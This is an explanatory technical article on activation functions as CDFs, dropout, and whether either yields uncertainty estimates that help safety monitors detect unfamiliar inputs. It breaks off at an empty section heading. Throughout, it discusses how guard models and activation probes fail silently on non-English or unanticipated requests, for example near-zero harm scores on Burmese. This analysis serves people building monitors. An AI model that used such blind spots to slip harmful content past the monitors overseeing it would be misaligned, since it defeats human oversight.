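# Activation functions as cumulative distribution functions, dropout, and the detection of unfamiliar inputs to safety monitors

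## What a safety monitor needs from an uncertainty estimate

Each unit in a deep neural network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called the pre-activation, applies a fixed curve called the activation function, and passes the result to the next layer. In a common encyclopedia account of deep learning, the activation function is interpreted probabilistically as a cumulative distribution function (CDF), the function F(z) that gives the probability that a random variable is at most z. According to the same account, this interpretation led to the introduction of dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen units to zero so that the network fits its training data less closely.

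If a unit's output is a probability, or if dropout makes the output of the whole network random, the network may already contain a measure of its own uncertainty. Such a measure could help people who build safety monitors, which are classifiers that read a model's inputs, outputs or internal activations and raise an alarm about harmful content or conduct. Like any classifier, a monitor can make mistakes on inputs unlike those in its training data. Does the CDF interpretation, or dropout built on it, yield a number that would flag those inputs?

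### A request in the wrong language

Suppose a company trains a monitor on English chatbot requests labeled harmful or harmless. The monitor outputs a probability of harm for each new request. Then a request arrives in Burmese, or in English but of a kind that nobody thought to include in the training data.

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, train monitors of this sort on WildGuardMix, which has about 86,800 labelled training prompts. Their simplest version is an activation probe, a small classifier on the language model's internal activations. It averages the activations over the words of the prompt, takes a weighted sum $s$, and turns $s$ into a probability with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. To save computation, they arrange several checks in a cascade. If the probability lies between a cut-off $\tau$ and $1-\tau$, the monitor runs a check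 that takes more computation; otherwise it keeps the result it has. With $\tau = 0.1$, the monitor runs no further check on a request that scores 0.03.

The dangerous mistake is a confident "harmless" verdict on a harmful request. A harmless Burmese request that scores 0.97 annoys a user, but a reviewer can overturn the verdict. A request that scores 0.5 goes to the next check. A harmful request that scores 0.03 goes through, and nothing in the logs sets it apart from the thousands of harmless requests with the same score. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes classifiers that "fail silently" in this way. Intermediate scores are also rare in practice. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined nine guard models, which are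 language models trained as monitors. For several of them, most predictions had a confidence between 90% and 100%, so a rule that escalates only doubtful cases would seldom fire.

Guard models can perform poorly in languages other than English. *SEA-Guard* (2026) reports how well ShieldGemma 2B, a small guard model from Google, judges chatbot responses in eight languages. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful items caught with the share of alarms that were right, is 42.2 out of 100 in English and 3.1 in Burmese. Its false alarm rate in Burmese is 0.0%. Together, the two Burmese figures imply that it caught under 2% of the harmful responses and called almost everything harmless. On RabakBench, a test set from Singapore described in *Lost in Localization* (2025), Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail has an F1 of 66.5 in Singlish and about 0.6 in both Chinese and Tamil. An unfamiliar type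 of request can cause a similar drop without any change of language. The 20 monitors in *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) lost about 36 points of average precision, a measure of how well they rank harmful requests above harmless ones, on one set of culture-specific requests, even when the requests were in English.

These figures count errors but don't show how confident the wrong verdicts were or how much Burmese each developer had in its training data. An unfamiliar language can also raise the unsafe score. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes training data designed to prevent a shortcut in which a non-Latin script alone raises that score. A monitor with this shortcut blocks harmless Burmese requests, which is inconvenient but noticeable.

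### What "uncertain" can mean

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. The Burmese request is OOD for the English monitor. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard illustration, in which a classifier of cats and dogs receives a picture of an airplane and neither label is correct. The monitor does have a correct label available, because a request in any language is either harmful or harmless. It may classify the Burmese request correctly, but its good results on English are no evidence that it will.

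Uncertainty about a label can be aleatoric or epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and more data of the same kind would not remove it. For example, an English benchmark labels "Write a plan for world domination" as harmful, while the rules behind *HaloGuard 1.0* class it as obvious hyperbole. A thousand more annotators would give a better estimate of what fraction of people object to the request, but they would still disagree. Epistemic uncertainty, such as the English monitor's uncertainty about Burmese, comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it.

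More data reduces a monitor's uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs only if the data carry information about those inputs. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two regions. All the training data lie in one region, where labels are coin flips. In the other region, a single hidden bit determines the label, and the training data carry no information about that bit. The uncertainty there stays at exactly one bit however large the training set grows, but one labelled example from that region removes it. Similarly, another million English requests may not reduce a monitor's uncertainty about Burmese requests, but a modest number of labelled Burmese requests would.

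A popular way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several networks separately from different random starts and measure how much they disagree. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) introduced this method, called a deep ensemble, with a default of five networks and averaged their predicted probabilities. Five monitors might output 0.96, 0.97, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.96 on an English request, but 0.04, 0.71, 0.12, 0.88 and 0.35 on a Burmese one. The wider spread on the Burmese request indicates higher epistemic uncertainty.

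The usual arithmetic splits the entropy $H$ of the averaged prediction $\bar p$ into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) \;=\; \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{M}\textstyle\sum_{m} H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{I}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here $p_m$ is the prediction of network $m$ out of $M$, and $I$ is the remainder, which measures how much the networks disagree. If four networks all output 0.5, the average is 0.5 and its entropy is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If two output 0.01 and two output 0.99, the average and its entropy are the same, but about 0.92 bits are epistemic. If all four output 0.03 on a harmful request in Burmese, the disagreement is zero, so it triggers no warning.

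That last case can happen. Young tested ensembles of eight small networks on a version of the two-region problem with a true epistemic uncertainty of 0.368 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). As training went on, the measured disagreement fell from 0.231 nats to 0.00035, because every network converged on the same hedged answer. This is a toy problem, and ensembles have a better record on realistic data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019) found them the most robust of the methods it compared when the data shifted. Still, calling one term of a formula "epistemic" does not guarantee that it measures ignorance. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) found that the two parts of the uncertainty estimate rose and fell together on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with a rank correlation of at least 0.78 for every method whose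 estimate it split this way.

### Calibration and detection are different properties

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, on a named population of inputs. If a monitor gives 1,000 English requests a 90% chance of being harmful and 900 of them are, it is calibrated on those requests. The common summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps by bin size:

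$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The population must be named because a monitor's error can vary widely from one population to another. Of the guard models that Liu and colleagues tested on user requests, WildGuard had the lowest average error, 14.4%, but its error was 4.4% on one set of requests and 33.8% on another.

The usual measure of detection is the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random OOD input above a random familiar one, where 0.5 is chance. Suppose three familiar requests in English have uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and two OOD requests in Burmese have scores of 0.3 and 0.5. The Burmese request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An operator also needs a threshold to act on the scores. A threshold of 0.25 flags both Burmese requests and one of the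 three English ones, so the false-alarm rate, the share of familiar inputs flagged, is one third.

In research papers, the "false positive rate" is often the share of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs that pass as familiar, rather than the share of familiar inputs that are flagged. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), for instance, reports this rate at the threshold that lets 95% of familiar inputs through, which fixes the false-alarm rate, as the term is used here, at 5%.

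The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged but ruins the calibration. The invented figures below show how much the two properties can differ. Both monitors correctly classify 85% of the English requests and half of the Burmese ones.

| Monitor | Requests | Stated confidence | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 English | 95% | 95% |
| A | 500 English | 75% | 75% |
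| A | 500 Burmese | 95% | 50% |
| A | 500 Burmese | 75% | 50% |
| B | 1,000 English | 99% | 85% |
| B | 1,000 Burmese | 97% | 50% |

Monitor A is perfectly calibrated on English, but its confidence has the same distribution on Burmese, so it detects unfamiliar requests no better than chance (AUROC 0.5). Monitor B is overconfident by 14 percentage points on English and 47 on Burmese, yet a threshold at 98% confidence separates the two languages without error.

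An early experiment produced something close to monitor B. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then showed it random noise. Its average confidence in the digit it predicted was 91%. Its confidence on real digits was usually higher, so confidence separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 0.90. The network used the GELU activation function, which multiplies the pre-activation by the CDF of a normal distribution, but having a CDF in every unit did not make the output a reliable probability on noise.

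Monitor A has counterparts as well. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) reports experiments in which an extra training term improved calibration on familiar data but did not improve OOD detection. Mucsányi and colleagues compared 19 uncertainty methods and found that performance on most tasks was at least somewhat correlated, but that OOD detection was an exception. Their best OOD detector, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training images, could not tell right answers from wrong ones on familiar photographs. It had also been tuned on the same image corruptions used in the test, and it lost its advantage when they became one step more severe.

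### Three tests

An uncertainty estimate used to detect Burmese inputs to the English monitor therefore has to pass three tests, and a good calibration score doesn't show whether it passes any of them.

1. Does the number depend on what was in the training data?
2. Does it rise on unfamiliar inputs?
3. Can an operator set a threshold on it at a tolerable false-alarm rate?

A monitor's uncertainty about an input should depend on how many similar examples were in its training data. If the training set had contained ten thousand Burmese requests, the monitor should be less uncertain about the next one. It is not enough that the training data shaped the weights, since that affects everything the network outputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted that dropout gives a sensible approximation to Bayesian uncertainty when its rate is not tuned on the training data. Bayesian uncertainty is based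 on the posterior, the range of networks that remain plausible given the data, so any sensible approximation has to depend on those data.

An uncertainty estimate can depend on the data and still fail to rise on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues explain that a classifier learns the features that separate its own classes, but training does not reward it for learning those that separate familiar inputs from everything else. A classifier trained on dogs and cats will label an airplane a dog with high confidence if the airplane happens to share a feature that distinguishes dogs from cats. Similarly, a monitor that has learned to detect certain English words may find none in a Burmese request and classify it as harmless with high confidence.

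Choosing a threshold is a separate problem because the AUROC averages over all pairs of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, while an operator has to use a single cut-off. If every Burmese request has an uncertainty of 0.5, 90% of English requests have 0.1, and the remaining 10% are ambiguous and have 0.9, the AUROC is 0.90, which looks respectable. But any threshold low enough to catch the Burmese requests also flags every ambiguous English one, which means 100,000 false alarms a day at a million English requests a day. Li and colleagues got a worse result with a real language model that judged with 96% accuracy whether one sentence follows from another. They used its uncertainty to detect sentence pairs from two other datasets. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector missed more than 95% of the pairs from one dataset and more than 92% from the other, which is about as well as it would have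 done by flagging 5% of all inputs at random.

What is tolerable depends on what happens to a flagged request. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes a language model that avoids false confidence by flagging every unfamiliar legal question, but is of little use to people who need legal answers. A monitor that sent every Burmese request to a human reviewer would be safe in the same sense, but only as long as the company could pay the reviewers.

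## The activation function as the CDF of a random threshold

The earliest artificial neurons were switches that added up their weighted inputs and output 1 if the sum reached a threshold and 0 otherwise. The CDF reading of activation functions makes this threshold random.

Let $z$ be the unit's pre-activation and $T$ its threshold, which takes a new random value each time the unit runs. The unit fires when $T$ is at most $z$, so

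$$P(\text{fire}) = P(T \le z) = F(z),$$

where $F$ is the CDF of the threshold. The study notes *4.3 Probabilistic Discriminative Models* write the same result as an integral of the threshold's density up to the pre-activation. The shape of the curve comes entirely from the distribution of $T$. If $T$ has a logistic distribution, which looks like a normal distribution with heavier tails, then $F$ is the sigmoid $\sigma$. If $T$ has a standard normal distribution, then $F$ is the normal CDF, written $\Phi$. At $z = 1$ the unit fires 73% of the time with the logistic threshold and 84% of the time with the normal one. Statisticians use both curves to model yes-or-no outcomes, under the names of logistic and probit regression, and Stan's *1.5 Logistic and probit regression*, from the manual of a statistics program, treats the choice of curve as the only difference between the two models.

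The randomness can also be in the input. A unit with its threshold fixed at zero fires when $z$ plus some noise is positive. If the noise is symmetric around zero, this happens with the same probability $F(z)$. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (Bengio, Léonard and Courville, 2013) uses this form and proves that a unit with logistic noise has a positive output with probability exactly $\sigma(z)$.

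Some networks contain random switches. The best-known early example is the Boltzmann machine of 1984, built from stochastic binary units that output 1 with probability $\sigma(z)$ and 0 otherwise. Such units are awkward to train because a switch's output is flat everywhere except at its threshold. Its derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere and doesn't show which way gradient descent should move the weights. Bengio and colleagues compare four ways to estimate a gradient anyway. The usual, cruder solution is to replace the random switch with a unit that outputs the probability $F(z)$ itself. A sigmoid unit with a pre-activation of 1 then outputs 0.73 on every run, which is the rate at which the random switch would fire.

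The claim that an activation function is a CDF, taken literally, best fits the hidden layers of older networks. A CDF rises from 0 to 1 and never falls. The sigmoid does this, and the hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh(z) = 2\sigma(2z) - 1$, is a CDF stretched to run from −1 to 1. According to *Deep Learning Activation Functions* (Hammad, 2024), the sigmoid was widely used in the early 1990s and the hyperbolic tangent prevailed by the end of that decade. By 2017 the most widely adopted function was the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs $\max(0, z)$. It has no upper limit, so it can't be a CDF. In ReLU and most of its successors, a CDF is only one factor of the function.

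### Units that gate their own input

Suppose that a unit outputs $z$ instead of 1 when its threshold is at most $z$, and 0 otherwise. Its average output is then $zF(z)$. *A Structural Interpretation of GELU and Threshold-Transmission Activations* (Rossi, 2026) shows that several familiar activation functions have this form and differ only in the distribution of the threshold.

| Distribution of the threshold | Gate $F(z)$ | Activation $zF(z)$ | Output at $z=1$ | Output at $z=-1$ |
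|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 1 if $z>0$, else 0 | ReLU | 1 | 0 |
| Standard normal | $\Phi(z)$ | GELU | 0.84 | −0.16 |
| Logistic | $\sigma(z)$ | SiLU, also called Swish | 0.73 | −0.27 |
| Uniform from −3 to 3 | $(z+3)/6$, kept between 0 and 1 | Hard swish | 0.67 | −0.33 |

GELU came from dropout. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, start with a random mask that multiplies $z$ by 1 with probability $\Phi(z)$ and by 0 otherwise. Ordinary dropout deletes every value with the same probability, whereas this mask deletes low values more often than high ones. They trained networks on handwritten digits and on speech with the random mask as the only nonlinearity and got competitive results. For GELU itself they replaced the mask with its average effect, $\Phi(z) \cdot z + (1-\Phi(z)) \cdot 0 = z\Phi(z)$, because "we often want a deterministic decision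 from a neural network". Dropout dates from 2012, so here dropout led to the CDF, the reverse of the common account.

Rossi keeps the same average but supplies a mechanism for the mask, which lets $z$ through when $z$ clears a normally distributed threshold. The argument borrows from inventory theory. If a shop stocks $z$ units and demand $T$ is random, the expected number left over is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(z-T,\,0)] = z\Phi(z) - \int_{-\infty}^{z} t\,\phi(t)\,dt = z\Phi(z) + \phi(z),$$

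where $\phi$ is the normal density. GELU is the first term without the second. The same calculation with a logistic threshold gives the softplus function, $\log(1+e^z)$, which is also the average output that Bengio and colleagues found for their noisy unit. Removing the corresponding correction from softplus leaves SiLU.

One random threshold therefore leads to two activation functions, depending on whether an open unit passes on $z$ or only the excess $z - T$. Probability theory gives no reason to prefer either. Rossi drops $\phi(z)$ for the practical reason that an input of zero then produces an output of zero instead of about 0.40.

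Most current language models use a descendant of SiLU called SwiGLU. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, notes that it has replaced functions like GELU, and *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that use it. SwiGLU computes two weighted sums of the same input, $z$ and $u$, and outputs $u \cdot z\sigma(z)$, so a logistic gate on $z$ controls how much of the product gets through. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), with 1.6 trillion parameters, also uses SwiGLU, with the gated part capped at 10 to keep training stable. But Raschka reports that Google's Gemma 3 uses GELU in place of SiLU, and the Nemotron-3 design that *Training nGPT* (2026) adopts uses the square of ReLU, where the threshold is always zero. OpenAI has not published full specifications for its recent GPT models.

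### The variance that the network throws away

A unit that really drew a random threshold would output either $z$ or 0. Its average output would be $z\Phi(z)$ with a normal threshold, and since its average squared output would be $z^2\Phi(z)$, its variance would be

$$z^2\Phi(z) - z^2\Phi(z)^2 = z^2\,\Phi(z)\,\bigl(1-\Phi(z)\bigr).$$

A GELU network computes the average of the random version's output but not its variance. At $z = 1$ the next layer receives only 0.84, where the random version would have sent 1 about 84% of the time and 0 otherwise. Once there is a further layer, the deterministic network no longer computes even the average of the random one. If the next unit is a ReLU that subtracts 0.9 from its input, the random version outputs 0.1 about 84% of the time, an average of 0.084, while the deterministic version outputs $\max(0,\ 0.84 - 0.9) = 0$.

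The discarded variance looks like a measure of uncertainty, and it would take little computation. The table gives its square root, the standard deviation, for a normal threshold and for the logistic threshold of SiLU. The figures come from the formulas, not from measurements on a network.

| Pre-activation $z$ | Probability that the normal gate opens | Standard deviation, normal threshold | Standard deviation, logistic threshold |
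|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.9987 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.9999997 | 0.003 | 0.41 |
| 10 | almost exactly 1 | almost exactly 0 | 0.07 |

With a normal threshold, the standard deviation peaks at about 0.38, near $z = 1.3$, and then falls quickly toward zero. With a logistic threshold, it peaks at about 0.66, near $z = 2.4$, and falls more slowly, but at DeepSeek-V4's cap of 10 it is less than 1% of the signal. Negative pre-activations of the same size give the same standard deviations.

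An engineer could restore the randomness by drawing a new threshold for every unit on each run, then run the same input several times and measure how much the outputs vary. Running a network repeatedly with dropout switched on works the same way, except that the dropout mask doesn't depend on $z$. With random thresholds, would the English monitor's outputs vary more on a Burmese request?

### Gate noise and familiarity

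The designer picks the threshold's distribution, usually for accuracy or speed, and it contains no information about the monitor's training data. Suppose one monitor was trained on ten thousand Burmese requests and another on none. If a unit in each has a pre-activation of 2, the standard deviation is 0.30 in both. The training data affect the standard deviation only through the weights that produced the 2.

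ReLU also shows that gate noise doesn't measure what a model knows. Its threshold never varies, so its gate noise is zero on every input, even those the model knows nothing about. Yet replacing SiLU with ReLU can have little effect on a language model's performance. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) compared the two in a model of 1.5 billion parameters and found equivalent loss, with slightly higher task accuracy for SiLU.

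A network can also learn part of the threshold's distribution. Rossi tested a uniform threshold from $-\beta$ to $\beta$, with the half-width $\beta$ learned during training. The learned values were about 1.25 and 1.14 in two small image models, and 0.70, 1.02 and 0.89 in three small language models, so $\beta$ depends on the data. But all the layers of a network share one $\beta$, which is the same for every input, so $\beta$ can't be used to distinguish an English request from a Burmese one.

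Hendrycks and Gimpel chose the normal distribution because pre-activations tend to follow one, especially with batch normalization, which rescales them using the mean and variance of a batch of training data. This reason suggests a better case for the CDF. If a unit's pre-activations on familiar inputs had a standard normal distribution, $\Phi(z)$ would be a percentile, the share of familiar inputs with a lower pre-activation, and would therefore carry information about the training data.

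In practice, pre-activations match a normal distribution only loosely. Rossi counted how many fell outside the range from about −1.25 to 1.25 in networks with uniform thresholds of that width. A standard normal distribution would put roughly 10% beyond each end. An image model had 9.4% below the range and 2.0% above it, and a language model trained on simple stories had 20.2% below and 0.35% above. Rossi therefore does not treat the normal threshold as a description of the pre-activations.

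Even a perfect match wouldn't help, because the gate noise shrinks when pre-activations are extreme. Under the percentile reading, a pre-activation of 5 would exceed all but about three in ten million familiar ones. That would be strong evidence of an unfamiliar input, yet the gate noise there is only 0.003. A detector would do better to look at how unusual $z$ is and ignore the gate. An unfamiliar input can also produce small or moderate pre-activations, and the noise may then be low, high or typical. The noise depends on the size of $z$, which is at best a rough guide to familiarity.

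### The sigmoid at the output

The final sigmoid of a monitor has the same formula as a sigmoid in a hidden layer, but its output has a better claim to be a probability, because the training data contain labels for it. Suppose that 70% of the English requests with a certain wording are harmful, and that the monitor gives all of them the same probability $p$. Its average loss on them, under the usual cross-entropy loss, is

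$$-0.7\log p - 0.3\log(1-p).$$

The expected loss is 0.61 at $p = 0.7$ and 0.76 at $p = 0.9$. It is lowest at $p = 0.7$, where its derivative is zero, so training pushes the output towards the observed frequency. No label records whether a hidden unit should have fired, so a hidden unit's value of 0.84 does not estimate how often anything happens.

At the output, the random threshold can also represent variation among annotators, each of whom labels a request harmful when its score exceeds a personal threshold. If these thresholds follow a logistic distribution, the sigmoid of the score is the share of annotators who would label the request harmful. An output of 0.5 on "Write a plan for world domination" would mean that the annotators split evenly. This disagreement is aleatoric uncertainty, and a monitor can estimate it well without estimating its epistemic uncertainty.

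The estimate is based on the requests in the training data. Training directly pushes $p$ toward the frequency of harm among English requests, although the guard models that Liu and colleagues tested show that the match can still be poor. If the training data contained no Burmese requests, training does not directly constrain $p$ for them, and the output is whatever the learned function happens to give when extended beyond its data.

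### How a ReLU network extends beyond its data

For ReLU networks there is a theorem about that extension. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, consider a classifier with ReLU units, a linear final layer, and a softmax, the extension of the sigmoid to several classes. They take almost any input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. Under a mild condition, the classifier's confidence in one of its classes approaches 100%:

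$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\ \max_k \frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_{r} e^{f_r(\alpha x)}} = 1,$$

where $f_k$ is the score for class $k$ before the softmax.

The proof uses the fact that a ReLU unit is linear on each side of zero. For any fixed pattern of units being on or off, each class score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The finitely many on-off patterns divide the input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides. As $\alpha$ grows, the input $\alpha x$ moves along a ray from the origin. The ray can't re-enter a convex region it has left, so it eventually stays in one region. From that point on, every score changes at a constant rate. The class with the fastest-growing score pulls ahead of the others without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

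The condition is that no two classes have identical weights within a region, because the gap between two such classes would never change. "Almost any" excludes directions in which two classes tie for the lead.

A monitor with a single input shows both the rule and the exception. Let its score be

$$s(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{ReLU}(x-2),$$

and suppose that all its training data lie between 0 and 3. Its probability of harm, $\sigma(s)$, is 0.73 at $x=0$, 0.50 at $x=1$ and 0.18 at $x=3$. Beyond $x = 2$ the score is simply $-x/2$. At $x = 10$, far from any data, the probability of harm is 0.7%, and at $x = 20$ it is 0.005%. The monitor becomes surer that the input is harmless the further it gets from anything it has seen. To the left of zero both ReLUs are off, the score stays at 1, and the probability stays at 0.73 forever. That is the flat case that the condition excludes.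 Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine in a normally trained network, unless the output is constant anyway.

Dividing all the scores by a fixed number, a common way to improve calibration, makes confidence rise more slowly, but confidence still approaches 100%.

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so images can't be scaled to infinity and the theorem does not apply to them directly. To test how soon the effect appears, Hein and colleagues trained networks on four sets of small images, multiplied random noise by a growing factor and recorded the factor at which confidence reached 99.9%. The median was 1.5 for handwritten digits, 28.1 for house numbers, and 8.1 and 9.9 for two collections of photographs. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. When they moved these values back into the range, at least 98.7% of the images in every dataset still got a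 confidence above 95%.

The results were less extreme on real but unfamiliar pictures. A network that sorted photographs into ten classes had an average confidence of 94.9% on new photographs of those classes and 80.0% on house numbers. Confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.85, well above chance. But the cut-off that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs also accepted 78% of the house numbers. CVPR Daily, a conference newsletter that interviewed Hein, concluded that a classifier's confidence cannot be used to trigger human intervention. That conclusion is too strong for an AUROC of 0.85, but it is fair for a monitor that has to catch most unfamiliar inputs while flagging only 5% of familiar ones.

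Training can lower confidence on inputs that the trainers anticipate. Hein and colleagues trained the same kind of network to give every class equal probability on noise images, including the nearby variants that raised its confidence most. Average confidence on house numbers fell from 80.0% to 26.3%, and the AUROC rose to 0.98. On photographs of a hundred other kinds of object, which look much more like the training images, confidence stayed at 76.4% and the AUROC barely changed. The limit at infinity also remains because the network still consists of ReLUs.

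Unlike a ReLU, GELU or SiLU network, the older radial basis function network includes its training points $x_l$ in its formula. It computes each score as a weighted sum of terms $e^{-\gamma\lVert x - x_l\rVert^2}$, which shrink as the input moves away from those points. Far from all of them, every score is close to zero, so each of the $K$ classes gets a probability of about $1/K$. Hein and colleagues prove this and give an explicit distance beyond which it holds.

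The theorem does not carry over directly to language models. GELU and SiLU are curved, although both approach ReLU for large pre-activations. SwiGLU multiplies two sums, so its output can grow with the square of its input, and *PowLU* (2026) links this growth to unstable training. Normalization is a larger obstacle. The models in *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) apply RMSNorm before and after each sub-layer. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, so multiplying the vector by ten does not change the output. The text input itself, such as a Burmese sentence, also cannot be scaled.

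The argument does apply to the simplest kind of activation probe, which has no ReLUs, so its score before the sigmoid has a single linear region. If Burmese requests produce activations far out on the "harmless" side, the probe will classify them as harmless with near certainty. If the activations fall near the boundary, it will output a value close to 0.5. The sigmoid converts position relative to the boundary into a probability and doesn't account for distance from the training data.

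## Dropout as a training penalty and as repeated test-time passes

A GELU or SiLU network replaces a random gate with its average, so two runs on the same Burmese request give the same output. Dropout makes the network random again, which in training acts as a penalty on large weights. If the engineer leaves dropout on after training, repeated runs on one request give different outputs, and the spread of those outputs could serve as the uncertainty estimate that a monitor needs.

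### The procedure

Let $a_j$ be the output of unit $j$ and $p$ the dropout rate. For every training example, dropout draws a fresh mask $r_j$, which is 0 with probability $p$ and 1 otherwise, and passes on

$$\tilde a_j = \frac{r_j\,a_j}{1-p}.$$

The division by $1-p$ makes up for the missing units. A unit survives with probability $1-p$, so the average of $\tilde a_j$ is $a_j$.

Suppose four units output 2, 1, 3 and 4, and the next unit gives them weights of 1, 2, −1 and 0.5. Their contributions are 2, 2, −3 and 2, which add up to a pre-activation of 3. With $p = 0.5$, dropout doubles the contributions of the units it keeps. If the mask removes only the second unit, the pre-activation is $4 - 6 + 4 = 2$. If it removes only the third, the pre-activation is 12. The average over all 16 possible masks is 3.

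The training step then runs as usual on the thinned network. Gradients flow only through the surviving units, and the next example gets a new mask. A network with $n$ units has $2^n$ possible thinned versions, all sharing one set of weights, and training samples most of them rarely or never.

After training, the standard practice is to switch the masks off and run the full network once. Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012), who introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors*, halved the outgoing weights at test time instead of scaling up the surviving outputs during training. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) point out in *Dropout* that the two conventions are equivalent if the learning rate and initial weights are adjusted to match.

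As with random thresholds, the single pass generally only approximates the average over all the thinned networks. If the unit in the example is a ReLU, its output averages 3.75 over the 16 masks, while the single pass gives 3. For a network with one hidden layer and a softmax output, Hinton and colleagues state that the single pass exactly equals the geometric mean of the predictions of all $2^N$ thinned networks, where $N$ is the number of hidden units. In deeper networks the approximation still works well. *An empirical analysis of dropout* (2013) reports that it was surprisingly close to the true average in ReLU networks small enough to run every thinned version. On handwritten digits, Srivastava and colleagues needed about 50 random passes to match the error rate of the single pass, and further passes improved on it only slightly.

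Dropout reduced errors on many benchmarks of its day. On handwritten digits, the best standard network that didn't use tricks such as extra distorted images made 160 errors on the test set. Hinton and colleagues cut this to about 130 with a dropout rate of 0.5 in the hidden layers, and to about 110 by also dropping 20% of the pixels. On a large collection of photographs, dropout in one layer lowered the error rate from 48.6% to 42.4%. Dropout helps less when data are very scarce. With only 100 or 500 training digits, Srivastava and colleagues found no improvement, because the network could memorise the examples despite the noise.

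### Did the CDF lead to dropout?

The common encyclopedia account traces dropout to the CDF, but the people who introduced it give other reasons.

Hinton and colleagues wanted to prevent co-adaptation, in which a unit becomes useful only in combination with several specific others. Such combinations can fit the training set closely but fail on new data. Because dropout may remove any of the other units, each unit has to be useful in many different combinations. Hinton and colleagues also present dropout as a way to average the predictions of a huge number of networks with little computation, and compare it to bagging, an older method that trains each model on a different random selection of the data. Srivastava and colleagues compare dropout to sexual reproduction, which breaks up sets of genes that work well only together and so may favour genes that are useful in many combinations. Their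 other analogy is that ten conspiracies of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one that needs fifty people to play their parts correctly.

Neither account mentions CDFs as a motive. Published motives are not a complete history of an idea, but little in the method itself suggests a CDF either. The dropout rate is the same for a unit with a pre-activation of −5 as for one with a pre-activation of 5. Dropout also doesn't need an activation function that resembles a CDF. In the digit experiments of Srivastava and colleagues, a dropout network with sigmoid units had an error rate of 1.35%, and the same network with ReLUs had 1.25%.

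The same paper applies dropout to a restricted Boltzmann machine, whose units switch on and off at random. Dropout first removes units at random, at a fixed rate. Each remaining unit then switches on with probability $\sigma(z)$, which is the random-threshold reading of the sigmoid.

A weaker version of the encyclopedia's claim is easier to defend, because probabilistic thinking did contribute to dropout in a broad sense. Srivastava and colleagues start from the Bayesian ideal of averaging over all possible weight settings, each weighted by its probability given the data, and offer dropout as a substitute that takes less computation. They also show that dropout falls short of this ideal. On a small genetics dataset, a Bayesian neural network scored 623 bits, a dropout network 567 and a standard network 440, where a higher score means the predicted probabilities are closer to the true ones.

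A year later, in 2013, Ba and Frey's *Adaptive dropout for training deep neural networks* replaced the fixed rate with one that depends on the input through a CDF. A unit in their network survives with probability $\sigma(\sum_i \pi_i a_i)$, where $\sigma$ is the CDF, the $a_i$ are the unit's inputs and the $\pi_i$ are a second set of weights. Setting all the $\pi_i$ to zero gives $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, the original dropout. When Ba and Frey trained the second set separately, it came out much like a scaled and shifted copy of the unit's ordinary weights. They therefore tied the two sets together, and the tied version did about as well, with 153 errors on handwritten digits against 158 for the separately trained version.

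With tied weights, the probability that dropout keeps a unit depends on the unit's own pre-activation. If the scale is 1 and the shift 0, a ReLU unit's average output is $\sigma(z)\max(0,z)$. Removing the ReLU leaves $z\sigma(z)$, which is SiLU. Hendrycks and Gimpel also removed the ReLU, but used a normal CDF instead of the logistic one, which gave them GELU. In their 2016 paper, they wrote that activation functions and dropout had until then "remained distinct", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one had led to the other four years earlier.

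### Dropout as a penalty on weights

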